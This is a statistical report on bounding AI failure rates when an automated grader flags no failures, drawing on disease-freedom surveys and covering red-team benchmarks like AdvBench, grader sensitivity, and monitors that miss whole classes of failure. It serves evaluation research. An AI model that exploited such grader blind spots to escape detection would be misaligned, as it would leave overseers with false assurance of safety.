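# Upper bounds on true failure rates when a grader flags nothing and its sensitivity is uncertain

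## What a count of zero flags can show

An automated grader is a program, usually a language model with written instructions, that reads an AI system's outputs and labels each one as a failure or not. Evaluators use graders because a test may produce thousands of outputs, more than people have time to read. Depending on the test, a failure may be a recipe for a weapon or an invented citation. When the grader flags no failures in the whole set, the result puts an upper bound on how often the system fails. This bound is above zero and depends on how many outputs the grader read and how good it is at recognising failures.

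The rest of this report uses a made-up example. An evaluator collects 3,000 independent outputs from a system, and the grader flags none of them. In a separate test, the same grader flagged 16 of 20 outputs that people had already confirmed as failures.

A flag is the grader's label "failure". The true failure rate, p, is the probability that an output from the tested distribution is a failure, whether or not the grader flags it. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the grader flags an output that is a failure. The grader caught 16 of 20 failures, so s is probably near 80%, but 20 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. Specificity, c, is the probability that the grader leaves an output unflagged when it is not a failure. Specificity is less in doubt than sensitivity because this grader can raise few false alarms. If it wrongly flagged even one sound output in a hundred, the chance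 of no flags in 3,000 would be less than one in a trillion. An upper bound is a ceiling on p that the evaluator states with a level of confidence.

### The bound for a perfect grader

Suppose for now that the grader catches every failure and never raises a false alarm, so zero flags means zero failures among the 3,000 outputs. If each output fails independently with probability p, the probability of no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)^n. For 3,000 outputs, this is 74% if the true failure rate is one in 10,000, 22% if it is one in 2,000, and about 0.25% if it is one in 500.

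Somewhere along that slope a clean sheet becomes too unlikely to take seriously, and convention puts the line at 5%. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean sheet would turn up one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 3,000 the answer is 0.0998%, or about one output in 1,002. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 2.996/n. Statisticians round this up to 3/n, which gives 0.1% here, and call the shortcut the rule of three.

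The approximation is good enough for nearly any purpose. For 250 items, the rule gives an upper bound of 1.2%, compared with an exact bound of 1.191% in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial inspection standard for samples with no defects. Even at 20 observations, the rule gives 15% where the exact answer is 14%, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues point out in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The rule errs on the high side, which is safer for an upper bound.

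The data do not determine the choice of 95% confidence. The same 3,000 clean outputs support a bound of 0.023% at 50% confidence, 0.077% at 90% and 0.153% at 99%. ASTM treats all such pairs of bound and confidence level as part of the conclusion, and mentions a proposal to make quoting four of them together standard practice. Few evaluators do this, and this report uses 95% from here on.

The rule reached a wide audience through medicine. Louis gave the result in *The American Statistician* in 1981, and two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand published "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the rule's best-known example. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients.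 A report on a new agent then described 167 patients with no reactions. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. An agent as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients about 78% of the time, so the report gave almost no reason to think the new agent was safer.

A decade later, Eypasch and colleagues made the same point to surgeons. They took published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which reported a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, and calculated an upper limit on the rate of such injuries for each series. The limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) explain in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events* that after no events in n patients, three events in another n patients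 would not be very surprising.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence level is a property of the procedure used to calculate the bound. ASTM correctly defines a confidence level as the share of cases in which the limits would cover the true value if someone repeated the sampling many times under identical conditions. Once the limits are calculated, they either cover the true value or they don't, so the result doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.1%. A few paragraphs after that definition, the same standard describes confidence as "the probability that the unknown parameter is not more than the upper bound", which is correct for a bound that hasn't been calculated yet but wrong for the number 0.1%.

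A 95% upper bound holds in at least 95% of all the tests the procedure could face, but it can be wrong much more often among tests with no flags, which are the ones people quote. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 AI systems fail at a rate of 0.11%, just over the 0.1% bound that a test with no flags gives, and that the other 100 never fail. Each system is tested on 3,000 outputs with a perfect grader. About 365 of the 9,900 show no failures by chance, as do all 100 of the systems that never fail. The evaluator reports "at most 0.1%" for these 465 or so systems and is wrong about 365 of them, or 78%. Any system with one or more failures in its sample gets a higher bound, which is above 0.11%, so the bound is wrong in less than 4% of all 10,000 tests.

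To calculate the probability that this particular system fails less than once in 1,000 outputs, an evaluator needs a prior distribution, which states how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The prior in the imaginary population favored high failure rates so strongly that the probability stayed low even after a test with zero flags. With a prior that favored lower failure rates, the probability could be well over 95%.

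Without a prior, we can still say that any true rate above 0.0998% would have produced zero flags less than 5% of the time, which is how the bound was derived. Such rates explain the result poorly, but the result does not refute them. A system with a failure rate of 0.12% would still pass this test about once in 37 attempts. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists the belief that values outside a 95% interval are refuted among its common errors. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* takes the strict view that confidence theory alone licenses no interpretation of a computed interval beyond the long-run behaviour of the procedure. In *Probabilistic Parameter Estimates that Require Less Small Print*, Hanley (2026), one of the two people who made the rule of three famous, concedes that users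 still misread these intervals after nearly a century of warnings.

### Clean sheets in red-team evaluations

In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output, and runs that produce none are common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the zero-count bound to such runs. One of her main cases is AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. No harmful responses in 520 prompts bounds the harm rate at 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. A true rate of 0.1% is well within that bound, and a model with that rate would give no harmful responses in 59.4% of such runs. Someone who wants to rule out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore learns very little from 520 prompts.

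Kaur calculates that the test needs 2,995 prompts to bring that 59.4% below 5%. The running example, with 3,000, just meets this requirement. The table gives the chance of zero flags at several true failure rates. The column for 3,000 outputs follows from the formula above, and the other columns are Kaur's.

| True failure rate | 520 outputs | 3,000 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
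| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 5.0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 74.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 90.5% |

Kaur asks how far a result of zero flags should shift the odds between two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate and a rate half as high. If the elevated rate is 1%, zero flags in 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, which is substantial. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. With the 3,000 outputs of the running example, it would be about 4.5, but at an elevated rate of one in 10,000, even that many outputs would barely shift the odds. If evaluators can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, zero flags cannot shift the odds by even a factor of two for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that evaluators should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of a bigger benchmark.

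The bound of 0.57% depends only on the count and the sample size, not on the harm rates, which she assumes because published estimates for frontier models are sparse. It covers only responses that her scoring rule marks as harmful, and not harmful responses that the rule misses. She holds that rule fixed, so the harm rate in her formulas is the rate under that rule. Under a stricter rule that also flagged borderline responses, the same model would have a higher harm rate.

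### Two conditions on the sample

Every bound of this kind, whatever it assumes about the grader, requires the outputs to come from the distribution the evaluator cares about and to be independent of one another.

Kaur addresses the first with a short argument that needs no data. Suppose a model fails only on a certain kind of request, which is very rare in the test and very common in use. The test will come out clean almost every time, yet the failure rate in use can be arbitrarily close to 100%. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, a clean test gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. Kaur also compared the wording of two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public log of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is weaker evidence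 than it looks, because the log mostly records ordinary use and the benchmarks imitate attackers, whose real traffic nobody has published at scale. In the running example, the 0.1% bound applies only to the process that produced the 3,000 outputs. It no longer applies if the developer updates the model or users start asking for other things.

Violations of independence are harder to notice. Test prompts often come in families of paraphrases of one template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well tends to handle the others well too. The usual correction is to divide n by the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of outputs per family and ρ is the correlation between outputs in the same family. The result is the effective sample size. If the 3,000 outputs came from 300 templates with 10 paraphrases each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective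 sample size about 1,579. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects a variance and the zero-count bound does not use one. She recommends the beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. With the same numbers, that model gives a bound of about 0.14%, so the shortcut is too pessimistic here. It does correctly raise the bound, because correlation within families always makes a count of zero more likely. In the extreme case, where all ten paraphrases succeed or fail together, the evaluator has 300 observations and the bound is 1%.

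Published results often leave out the information readers need to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four problem cases among 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. It did mention that about half the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were bad. The rate that matters to users is the rate per response, which readers cannot calculate from the card.

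In the running example, both conditions hold by assumption: the 3,000 outputs are independent and come from the distribution of interest. But we can't assume a perfect grader, because this one missed 4 of the 20 failures that the evaluator gave it. A grader that missed every failure would also have returned zero flags, however often the system failed. The 0.1% is therefore an upper bound only on the detected rate, q, which is the probability that the grader flags an output. An upper bound on the true failure rate must also account for the failures that the grader would miss.

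## The upper bound when the grader's sensitivity is known

We first assume that the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity exactly. Nobody does in practice, but this assumption gives the simplest correct formula, which the more realistic methods build on.

A flag can arise in two ways. Either the output is a failure and the grader catches it, which has probability p × s, or the output is sound and the grader flags it by mistake, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − c). The detected rate is the sum:

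q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c).

Epidemiologists use this calculation for diagnostic tests, as in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection*, and researchers have recently begun using it to evaluate AI. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the highest failure rate a user will tolerate into the rate at which an AI grader would then flag outputs. They exclude graders for which s equals 1 − c, which flag failures and sound outputs equally often, so their labels carry no information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also estimates failure rates using the grader's rates of true and false flags.

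If the grader raises no false flags, c is 1 and q is simply ps. Each output then stays unflagged with probability 1 − ps, and the probability of zero flags in n independent outputs is (1 − ps)^n. As with the perfect grader, the upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s, or about 3/(ns).

When the grader's sensitivity s is known, the upper bound is the perfect-grader bound divided by s. In the running example, if s is exactly 0.8, the bound is 0.0998% / 0.8 = 0.125%, or about one output in 800. A perfect grader would give about the same bound with 2,400 outputs as this grader gives with 3,000. If several graders split the batch, their equivalent numbers of perfectly graded outputs add up. For example, if one grader with 90% sensitivity reads half the batch and another with 50% reads the other half, the test is equivalent to 1,350 + 750 =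 2,100 perfectly graded outputs, and the bound is 0.143%.

The formula is standard in veterinary medicine, and *Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) lists it among the tools for showing that a herd is free of a disease. The same list gives an ordinary confidence interval for the true rate, which is the estimate plus or minus a margin proportional to √(q(1 − q)/n), with the observed share of flags in place of q. With no flags and c = 1, the estimate and the margin are both zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The normal approximation behind this interval fails when the count is zero, so an evaluator has to use the binomial formula above.

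### The data determine only the product

The probability of zero flags depends on p and s only through their product. A system that fails once in 10,000 outputs, checked by a grader that catches 90% of failures, has the same ps as a system that fails 90 times in 10,000, checked by a grader that catches 1%. In both cases ps is 0.00009, and 3,000 outputs produce zero flags 76% of the time. Grading three million outputs would measure the product far more precisely, but the two cases would still fit the results equally well. p and s are therefore not separately identifiable from such data.

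A grader can catch most failures and still miss every failure of one kind. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the recorded runs of AI agents that carry out clinical tasks. A benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the planted errors but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. If skipping that check were a system's only kind of failure, the system could fail in every run and this grader would probably flag nothing. Agents also made this mistake in unmodified runs. Among 587 of these that the benchmark grader had accepted, a rule-based checker flagged nine in which the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the laboratory result it needed to justify that decision.

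The s in the formula is therefore the share of this system's failures that the grader catches. It depends on both the grader and the mix of failures the system produces, so a figure like 91% measured elsewhere applies here only if the mix is the same.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent in everyday use that raised no alarms in its first 12 days of enforcement. Its developers did not report a precision, the share of alarms that are correct, because with no alarms it would be zero divided by zero. They also counted no missed failures, but they could count one only if a person noticed it first, and nobody did. The monitored system had meanwhile improved, and the developers concede that they cannot separate this from the monitor's own performance. The 12 days without alarms are consistent with a monitor that works and had nothing to find, but also with one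 that would have missed any failures that occurred.

The value of s must come from outside the zero-flag test. In *Principles for the Design and Conduct of Surveys*, a set of standards for surveys of disease in fish and shellfish, Cameron writes that investigators should ideally measure a test's sensitivity in the population they are surveying, but that this is impossible if the population has no infection. As a substitute, he prefers measurements from a similar infected population elsewhere or from experimentally infected animals. Failing that, he accepts studies of dissimilar populations and, as a last resort, expert opinion, though he expects assessors to question any expert who claims 100% sensitivity. The 20 known failures in the running example correspond to Cameron's infected animals.

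### False flags cannot make the bound too low

Setting c to 1 is the cautious choice for an upper bound, even though real graders do raise false flags. The term (1 − p)(1 − c) is never negative, so q is at least ps, and the probability of zero flags, (1 − q)^n, is at most (1 − ps)^n. If the true failure rate p is above the bound (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/s, then (1 − ps)^n is below 5%, and so is (1 − q)^n. The bound therefore fails in fewer than 5% of tests with or without false flags, and if there are false flags, it is higher than it needs to be.

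An evaluator who knows the false-flag rate, f = 1 − c, can claim a smaller upper bound. Solving the equation for p gives (0.0998% − f)/(s − f) in the running example. If the grader wrongly flags one sound output in 2,000, this is 0.062%, about half the earlier figure. Such a grader would raise 1.5 false flags in 3,000 outputs on average, so zero flags would be somewhat unlikely even if the system never failed, and the result therefore rules out lower failure rates. But the smaller bound holds only if the grader really does raise false flags at that rate. If it never raises any, a system with a failure rate of 0.07% would get zero flags 19% of the time, and the evaluator would wrongly exclude that rate each time. If f is above 0.0998%, the formula gives a negative number. Even a system that never fails would then get zero flags less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator should doubt the value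 of f.

The same mistake is more damaging in surveys that tolerate a few positive results. Handali and Pawitan (2012), in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, calculate how many positive tests a region may have before health officials can no longer declare it free of a tapeworm infection, which requires 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people carry it. Among 500 people, the limit is fewer than 15 positives for a test with 96% specificity and fewer than 8 for one with 98%. They warn that underestimating specificity could lead officials to declare an infected region free. If the true specificity were 98% but officials used the limit for 96%, they would declare a region with exactly 1% prevalence free about half the time, instead of at the intended rate of about 1%.

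### When people review the flags

In most real tests the grader flags something. Suppose it flags 40 of the 3,000 outputs, and people read all 40 and decide that none is a failure. The evaluator may treat this as a zero-flag result, but the sensitivity in the formula becomes that of the grader and reviewer together, because a failure is now confirmed only if the grader flags it and the reviewer agrees. If the grader catches 80% of failures and the reviewer confirms 90% of those, together they catch 72%, and the bound rises from 0.125% to 0.139%.

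Animal-health authorities have long relied on confirmation of this kind, and it is their main reason for taking specificity as 100%. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, explain that when an infection is absent or rare, investigators follow up every positive until they can confirm or dismiss it. They add that the assumption may fail where the infection is common or nobody runs confirmatory tests. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US Department of Agriculture's animal-health service (USDA APHIS), explains that a protocol with near-perfect specificity loses sensitivity, because each further check is another chance to dismiss a true case. The agency therefore uses the sensitivity of the whole protocol in its formula, including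 the effect of errors in collecting, handling and shipping the specimen.

The 90% in this example is the share of flagged failures that the reviewer confirms, but often the evaluator knows only how well reviewers recognise failures in general. Sergeant multiplies the sensitivities of successive tests, which is correct if their errors are independent. Cameron calls that assumption invalid and accepts the multiplication only until something better is available. If the reviewer would miss 10% of all failures, the pair would catch between 70% and 80%. It would catch 80% if the grader also misses all the failures that the reviewer would miss, and 70% if the grader flags all of them. At 70%, the bound is 0.143%.

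In the running example, 16 out of 20 is the measured sensitivity of the grader alone. If people reviewed its flags, the evaluator would have to send the known failures through the same review, without telling the reviewers which outputs were known failures.

### Failures in the batch and failures to come

The bound of 0.125% applies to the process that generates outputs, and so to future outputs from the same process. An evaluator may instead want to know D, the number of failures among the 3,000 outputs already graded, perhaps because someone plans to publish them. The grader misses each failure with probability 1 − s, so if the misses are independent, the probability of zero flags is (1 − s)^D. With s = 0.8, this probability is 20% for one failure and 4% for two. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore exclude two or more failures in the batch, but not one.

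The largest D that the result does not exclude is 1 for a sensitivity of 90%, 4 for 50% and 28 for 10%. The size of the batch does not affect these values, because the grader has read all of it.

One failure in 3,000 is a rate of 0.033%, about a quarter of the bound on the future rate, so an evaluator who quoted the batch figure as a failure rate would be far too optimistic. The bound on the future rate has to allow for sampling luck as well as the grader's misses. At a true rate of 0.125%, about 2.4% of batches contain no failures, and in another 2.6% the grader misses every failure, so the chance that it flags nothing is 5%. With a perfect grader there would be no doubt about the batch, but the bound on the future rate would still be 0.1%.

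A finite log from which the grader has read only a sample falls between these two cases. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, solved this problem for animal herds. Most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an infinite population or both. Their formula, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade* writes out in full, takes each number of infected animals that the sample might contain, multiplies its probability by the probability of the test results given that number, and sums the products. If no animal tests positive and the test gives no false positives, the probability of the results is (1 − s)^y when the sample contains y infected animals. The sum reduces to (1 − s)^D if the sample is the whole population, and approaches (1 − ps)^n if the population is very large.

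Sergeant gives a shortcut for the same quantity, (1 − s × n/N)^D, where N is the size of the population. Suppose the system has logged 10,000 outputs and the grader has read a random 3,000 of them, again with 80% sensitivity. Each failure has a 24% chance of being flagged, because it has to be in the sample and the grader has to catch it. If the grader flags nothing, the evaluator can exclude 11 or more failures in the log. To exclude a given number of failures, an evaluator has to read the same share of the population, whatever the population's size. With a protocol that is 86% sensitive, USDA APHIS needs to test 59 animals out of 200 to detect infection when ten are infected, and 300 out of 1,000.

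All the batch formulas assume that the grader misses failures at random. A grader that missed 9% of errors at random would miss 38 in a row less than once in 10^39 attempts, yet the clinical benchmark's grader missed 38 in a row because the errors were all of one kind. The bound on the future rate still holds when the grader misses some kinds of failure more than others, as long as s is the correct average over the system's failures and the outputs are independent. The bound on the batch count is less reliable, since the failures in one batch may happen to be mostly of the kind that the grader cannot detect.

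### Surveys for freedom from disease

A country that wants to export cattle or shrimp may have to show that its animals are free of an infection. Cameron explains the logic of the veterinary surveys used for this. The investigator first chooses a design prevalence, the lowest level at which the infection would plausibly exist if it were present at all. The null hypothesis is that the infection exists at this level or above. If the survey had at least a 95% probability of detecting such an infection and found nothing, the investigator rejects the null hypothesis. This reverses the usual burden of proof in statistics, because a small or careless survey leaves the country classed as infected.

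The design prevalence is the upper bound chosen in advance. Solving (1 − ps)^n = 0.05 for n gives the sample size, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ps). To exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000, an evaluator needs 3,744 outputs with a grader of 80% sensitivity, compared with 2,995 with a perfect grader. For tests that give false positives, Cameron and Baldock's method also returns a cut-point, which Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes as the number of positives that still allows the claim that the true rate is below the design prevalence.

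Veterinarians then go from the upper bound to concluding that there is no infection, a step AI evaluators usually can't take. Cameron's example is a virus in young shrimp. If any are infected, their parents carried the virus, so a large share of the batch should have it. A prevalence below 1% is therefore implausible, and evidence against 1% or more is also evidence that there is no infection. One bad output from an AI system doesn't spread to others, and there is no similar reason to rule out a failure rate of one in a million, so evaluators can usually conclude only that the rate is below the bound.

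Even for infections, the step depends on a sensible design prevalence. *Monitoring Pathogens in Free-Living Large Herbivores in a Nature Reserve* (Marcelino, Keizer and colleagues, 2025) uses Cameron and Baldock's method for years in which every test in a Dutch reserve was negative. The reserve's programme aims to sample 11 animals per species per year, a number that assumes a design prevalence of 25% and a perfect test. In a large population, 11 negatives from a perfect test bound the prevalence at about 24%. If the test's sensitivity were 80%, the bound would be 30%, which is above the design prevalence.

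The sensitivity of polio surveillance is hard to measure. Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely Nigeria's surveillance was to detect wild poliovirus in *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*. For the part of surveillance that looks for paralysed children, they multiplied the probabilities of each step from infection to report. About 0.5% of infections cause paralysis, health services are notified of roughly 90% of those cases, and the laboratory detects the virus in 97% of adequate samples. If workers collect adequate samples from 85% of cases, the official target, the system detects about one infection in 270. It can still be useful because it covers millions of children, and a second system tests wastewater.

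From July 2014, Nigeria went 23 months without a detection. The model of Nightingale and colleagues puts the probability that the virus had gone by then at 85%, a figure that also requires a prior. The virus had been circulating all along and was detected again in July 2016, which is compatible with an 85% probability. An earlier modelling study, which Nightingale and colleagues describe, used data up to March 2015 and gave a probability of more than 99% that surveillance would find a case by the end of that year if the virus was still there. Surveillance found none. That study had made only a crude allowance for imperfect surveillance, so an overestimate of sensitivity is a more likely explanation than chance.

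### Checking the REACT figures

*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus* (Riley, Atchison and colleagues, 2021) includes a small table that applies the known-sensitivity formula. The REACT team sent COVID-19 tests to randomly chosen people in England and wanted enough swabs from each of 315 local areas for a result with no positives to be informative. They assumed a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 65%, a little below the roughly 70% achieved by swabs in clinics, because people at home would be swabbing themselves. With 476 tests in an area and no positives, the table excludes a prevalence above 1.2% "with a confidence of 95%".

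The formula in this section gives 0.97%. The results differ because the formula gives a one-sided 95% limit, while the protocol uses a two-sided 95% interval. A two-sided interval leaves 2.5% in each tail, so its upper end is a one-sided limit at 97.5% confidence, and the 0.05 in the formula becomes 0.025. Elsewhere in the protocol, Riley and colleagues say they calculate prevalence with two-sided intervals.

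| Negative tests in an area | REACT table | One-sided 95% limit | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 317 | 1.7% | 1.45% | 1.78% |
| 476 | 1.2% | 0.97% | 1.19% |

The two-sided limit reproduces the figure for 476 tests and comes close for 317, where correct rounding would give 1.8%. A confidence level of about 97.3% would reproduce both figures, but nobody uses that level, so a rounding error is more likely. In AI evaluations with zero flags, the two-sided convention gives a bound 23% higher than the one-sided convention, which would raise the running example from 0.125% to 0.154%. Both conventions are legitimate, but a reader can't compare two published bounds without knowing which one each evaluator used.

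The assumed sensitivity affects the result even more. With a perfect test, 476 negatives would put the two-sided upper bound on prevalence at 0.77%, and assuming 65% sensitivity raises it to 1.2%. If people swabbing themselves at home had caught only half of infections, the correct bound would have been 1.5%, and the team could not have discovered the error from negative swabs, however many it collected.

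## Confidence bounds when sensitivity is estimated from known failures

In the running example, the evaluator estimates the grader's sensitivity at 80% because it flagged 16 of 20 confirmed failures. A grader that catches only 65% of failures would flag at least 16 of 20 about 12% of the time. For such a grader, zero flags in 3,000 outputs would give an upper bound of 0.154% on the true failure rate, compared with 0.125% at 80% sensitivity. An evaluator who treats the 80% as exact therefore loses the 95% guarantee.

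A valid bound has to account for chance in both samples. The 3,000 outputs may contain unusually few failures that the grader would catch, and the 20 known failures may be unusually easy to catch. The methods below account only for this sampling variation. They assume the known failures are a random sample of the failures the system produces, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

### The two-part bound

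The simplest valid method divides an upper limit on the flag rate by a lower limit on the grader's sensitivity. Splitting the permitted 5% error equally between the two limits gives each one 97.5% confidence.

The first is an upper limit on the detected rate q. If the grader flags none of n outputs, this limit is q_U = 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the perfect-grader formula with 0.025 in place of 0.05. For 3,000 outputs, the limit is 0.123%.

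The second is a lower limit on sensitivity, s_L. If the grader caught k of m known failures, s_L is the sensitivity at which catching k or more would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σ C(m, j) × s^j × (1 − s)^(m−j) = 0.025, summing over j from k to m.

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson limit. It uses the binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, so it has at least the stated confidence for any sample size and any true sensitivity. A grader with 60% sensitivity would catch 16 or more of 20 failures 5.1% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity would do so 0.6% of the time. The probability is 2.5% at a sensitivity of 56.3%, so s_L is 56.3%. If the grader catches every known failure, the equation reduces to s_L = 0.025^(1/m). If it catches none, s_L is zero and the test gives no upper bound.

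The two-part bound is q_U / s_L. In the running example it is 0.123% / 0.563 = 0.218%, or about one output in 458.

Since q is at least ps, with or without false flags, p is at most q/s. If q is at most q_U and s is at least s_L, then q/s is at most q_U / s_L, and the bound holds. The bound can therefore fail only if at least one of the two limits is wrong. Each limit is wrong in at most 2.5% of studies, and the probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the two probabilities (the union bound), so the two-part bound fails in at most 5% of studies.

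The argument works even if the two samples are dependent. When they are independent, as they usually are, 97.47% confidence limits are enough, but using them lowers the bound only from 0.218% to 0.217%.

| Known failures caught | Lower limit on sensitivity (97.5%) | Two-part bound, equal split | Two-part bound, 4% for q and 1% for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28.4% | 0.433% | 0.483% |
| 16 of 20 | 56.3% | 0.218% | 0.206% |
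| 80 of 100 | 70.8% | 0.174% | 0.155% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% | 0.148% | 0.135% |

The grader caught 80% of the known failures in each of the first three rows, but the equal-split bound falls from 0.433% to 0.174% as the validation set grows. Even when the grader catches all 20 of 20 known failures, the bound stays well above the 0.0998% for a grader known to be perfect, because a grader with 83% sensitivity could plausibly have caught all 20.

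Grading ten times as many outputs without a flag would lower the bound tenfold, to 0.0218%, but that is still 2.2 times the bound for a perfect grader on the same number of outputs. The 2.2 is the product of two factors: 1.78, from dividing by s_L, and 1.23, from using 97.5% instead of 95% confidence for q. Grading more outputs changes neither factor, but a larger validation set would usually reduce the first.

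### Splitting the 5% unequally

The two limits don't have to share the error equally. The last column of the table uses a 4% error for the limit on q and 1% for the limit on s. In the running example, this lowers q_U by 13% and s_L by 7%, so the bound drops from 0.218% to 0.206%. The best split, about 3.9% and 1.1%, gives almost the same bound. The reverse split, with 1% for q and 4% for s, gives 0.261%.

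The best split depends on the size of the validation set. With only five known failures, an equal split is close to the best choice. The 4%/1% split sets a stricter lower limit on sensitivity, which raises the bound from 0.433% to 0.483%. With a large validation set, the evaluator can give nearly all the error to q. Under an equal split, the bound would still be 0.154% even with an unlimited number of known failures, 80% of them caught, because half of the permitted error would go to the sensitivity limit, where it would no longer lower the bound.

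The evaluator has to choose the split before seeing the results, because the union bound adds two error probabilities that must be fixed in advance. If the evaluator tries several splits and reports the lowest bound, that bound will be wrong whenever any of the bounds is wrong, which can happen in more than 5% of studies. The choice may depend on n and m, which the evaluator knows beforehand, but not on k. Choosing in advance raises the bound very little. After 20 catches out of 20, the 4%/1% split gives 0.135%, and the best split in hindsight would give 0.134%.

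### How often the two-part bound is wrong

The proof shows that the bound is wrong in at most 5% of studies, but the actual share is usually far smaller. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80%, the true failure rate is 0.2%, and the evaluator uses the equal split. The bound falls below 0.2% only if the grader flags nothing in 3,000 outputs and catches at least 17 of the 20 known failures. These events have probabilities of 0.82% and 41%, so the bound is wrong in about 0.34% of studies.

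The proof counts a study as a failure if either limit fails, but the upper bound q_U/s_L often holds even when one of them does. If s_L is slightly too high and q_U is far above the true detected rate, q_U/s_L still exceeds p. A less conservative method could therefore give a smaller upper bound with the same guarantee, and evaluators might look for such a method among the standard corrections for imperfect tests.

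### The Rogan-Gladen estimate and the Lang-Reiczigel interval

The best-known correction is an estimate that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. It solves the equation for the detected rate to get the true rate:

estimated p = (share flagged + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this estimate for AI graders, along with Lang and Reiczigel's (2014) confidence interval. The positive class is a correct answer in the 2026 paper and a failure here, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but leaves the algebra unchanged.

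With no flags in the test and no false flags in validation, the estimate is 0/s. It is zero whether the grader catches 90% of failures or 10%. Any information about sensitivity has to enter through the width of the interval, which depends on the sum of three variances:

q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m.

In the middle term, m₀ is the number of sound outputs in the validation set. The interval extends on either side of its centre by 1.96 times the square root of this sum, divided by s + c − 1. Only the last term reflects uncertainty about sensitivity, and it almost vanishes when failures are rare because it contains the square of the failure rate. The formula measures how much the estimate would move if s were slightly different, and an estimate of zero doesn't move. The upper limit depends strongly on s, but the formula doesn't evaluate the uncertainty at that limit.

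With no flags, the raw counts would again give an interval of zero width. Like Lang and Reiczigel, Lee and colleagues avoid this by smoothing the counts. Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation count, and about 1.92 of each to the test count. The 16 catches out of 20 become 17 out of 22, a sensitivity of 77.3%.

Smoothing the specificity can make the estimated failure rate negative. Suppose the evaluator also validated the grader on 100 sound outputs and it flagged none of them. Smoothing turns this into 101 out of 102, which implies a false-flag rate of 0.98%. A grader with that rate would raise about 29 false flags in 3,000 outputs, but this one raised none, so the smoothed estimate of the failure rate is −1.20%. A small correction moves the centre of the interval to −1.35%, and the margin is 2.55%, so the upper limit is about 1.2%.

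That is more than five times the two-part bound. Almost all of the variance (98.6%) comes from the specificity term, and only 1.2% comes from the sensitivity term. A one-sided 95% limit from the same formula would be 0.81%. With 1,000 sound validation outputs instead of 100, the two-sided upper limit falls to 0.23%. The formula estimates specificity only from the validation set, although the 3,000 unflagged outputs are better evidence of it.

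If the evaluator enters a specificity of exactly 100%, the upper limit is a sensible-looking 0.206% when the grader has caught 16 of 20 known failures. If the grader had caught 4 of 5 instead, the limit would rise only to 0.243%, while the equal-split two-part bound would double.

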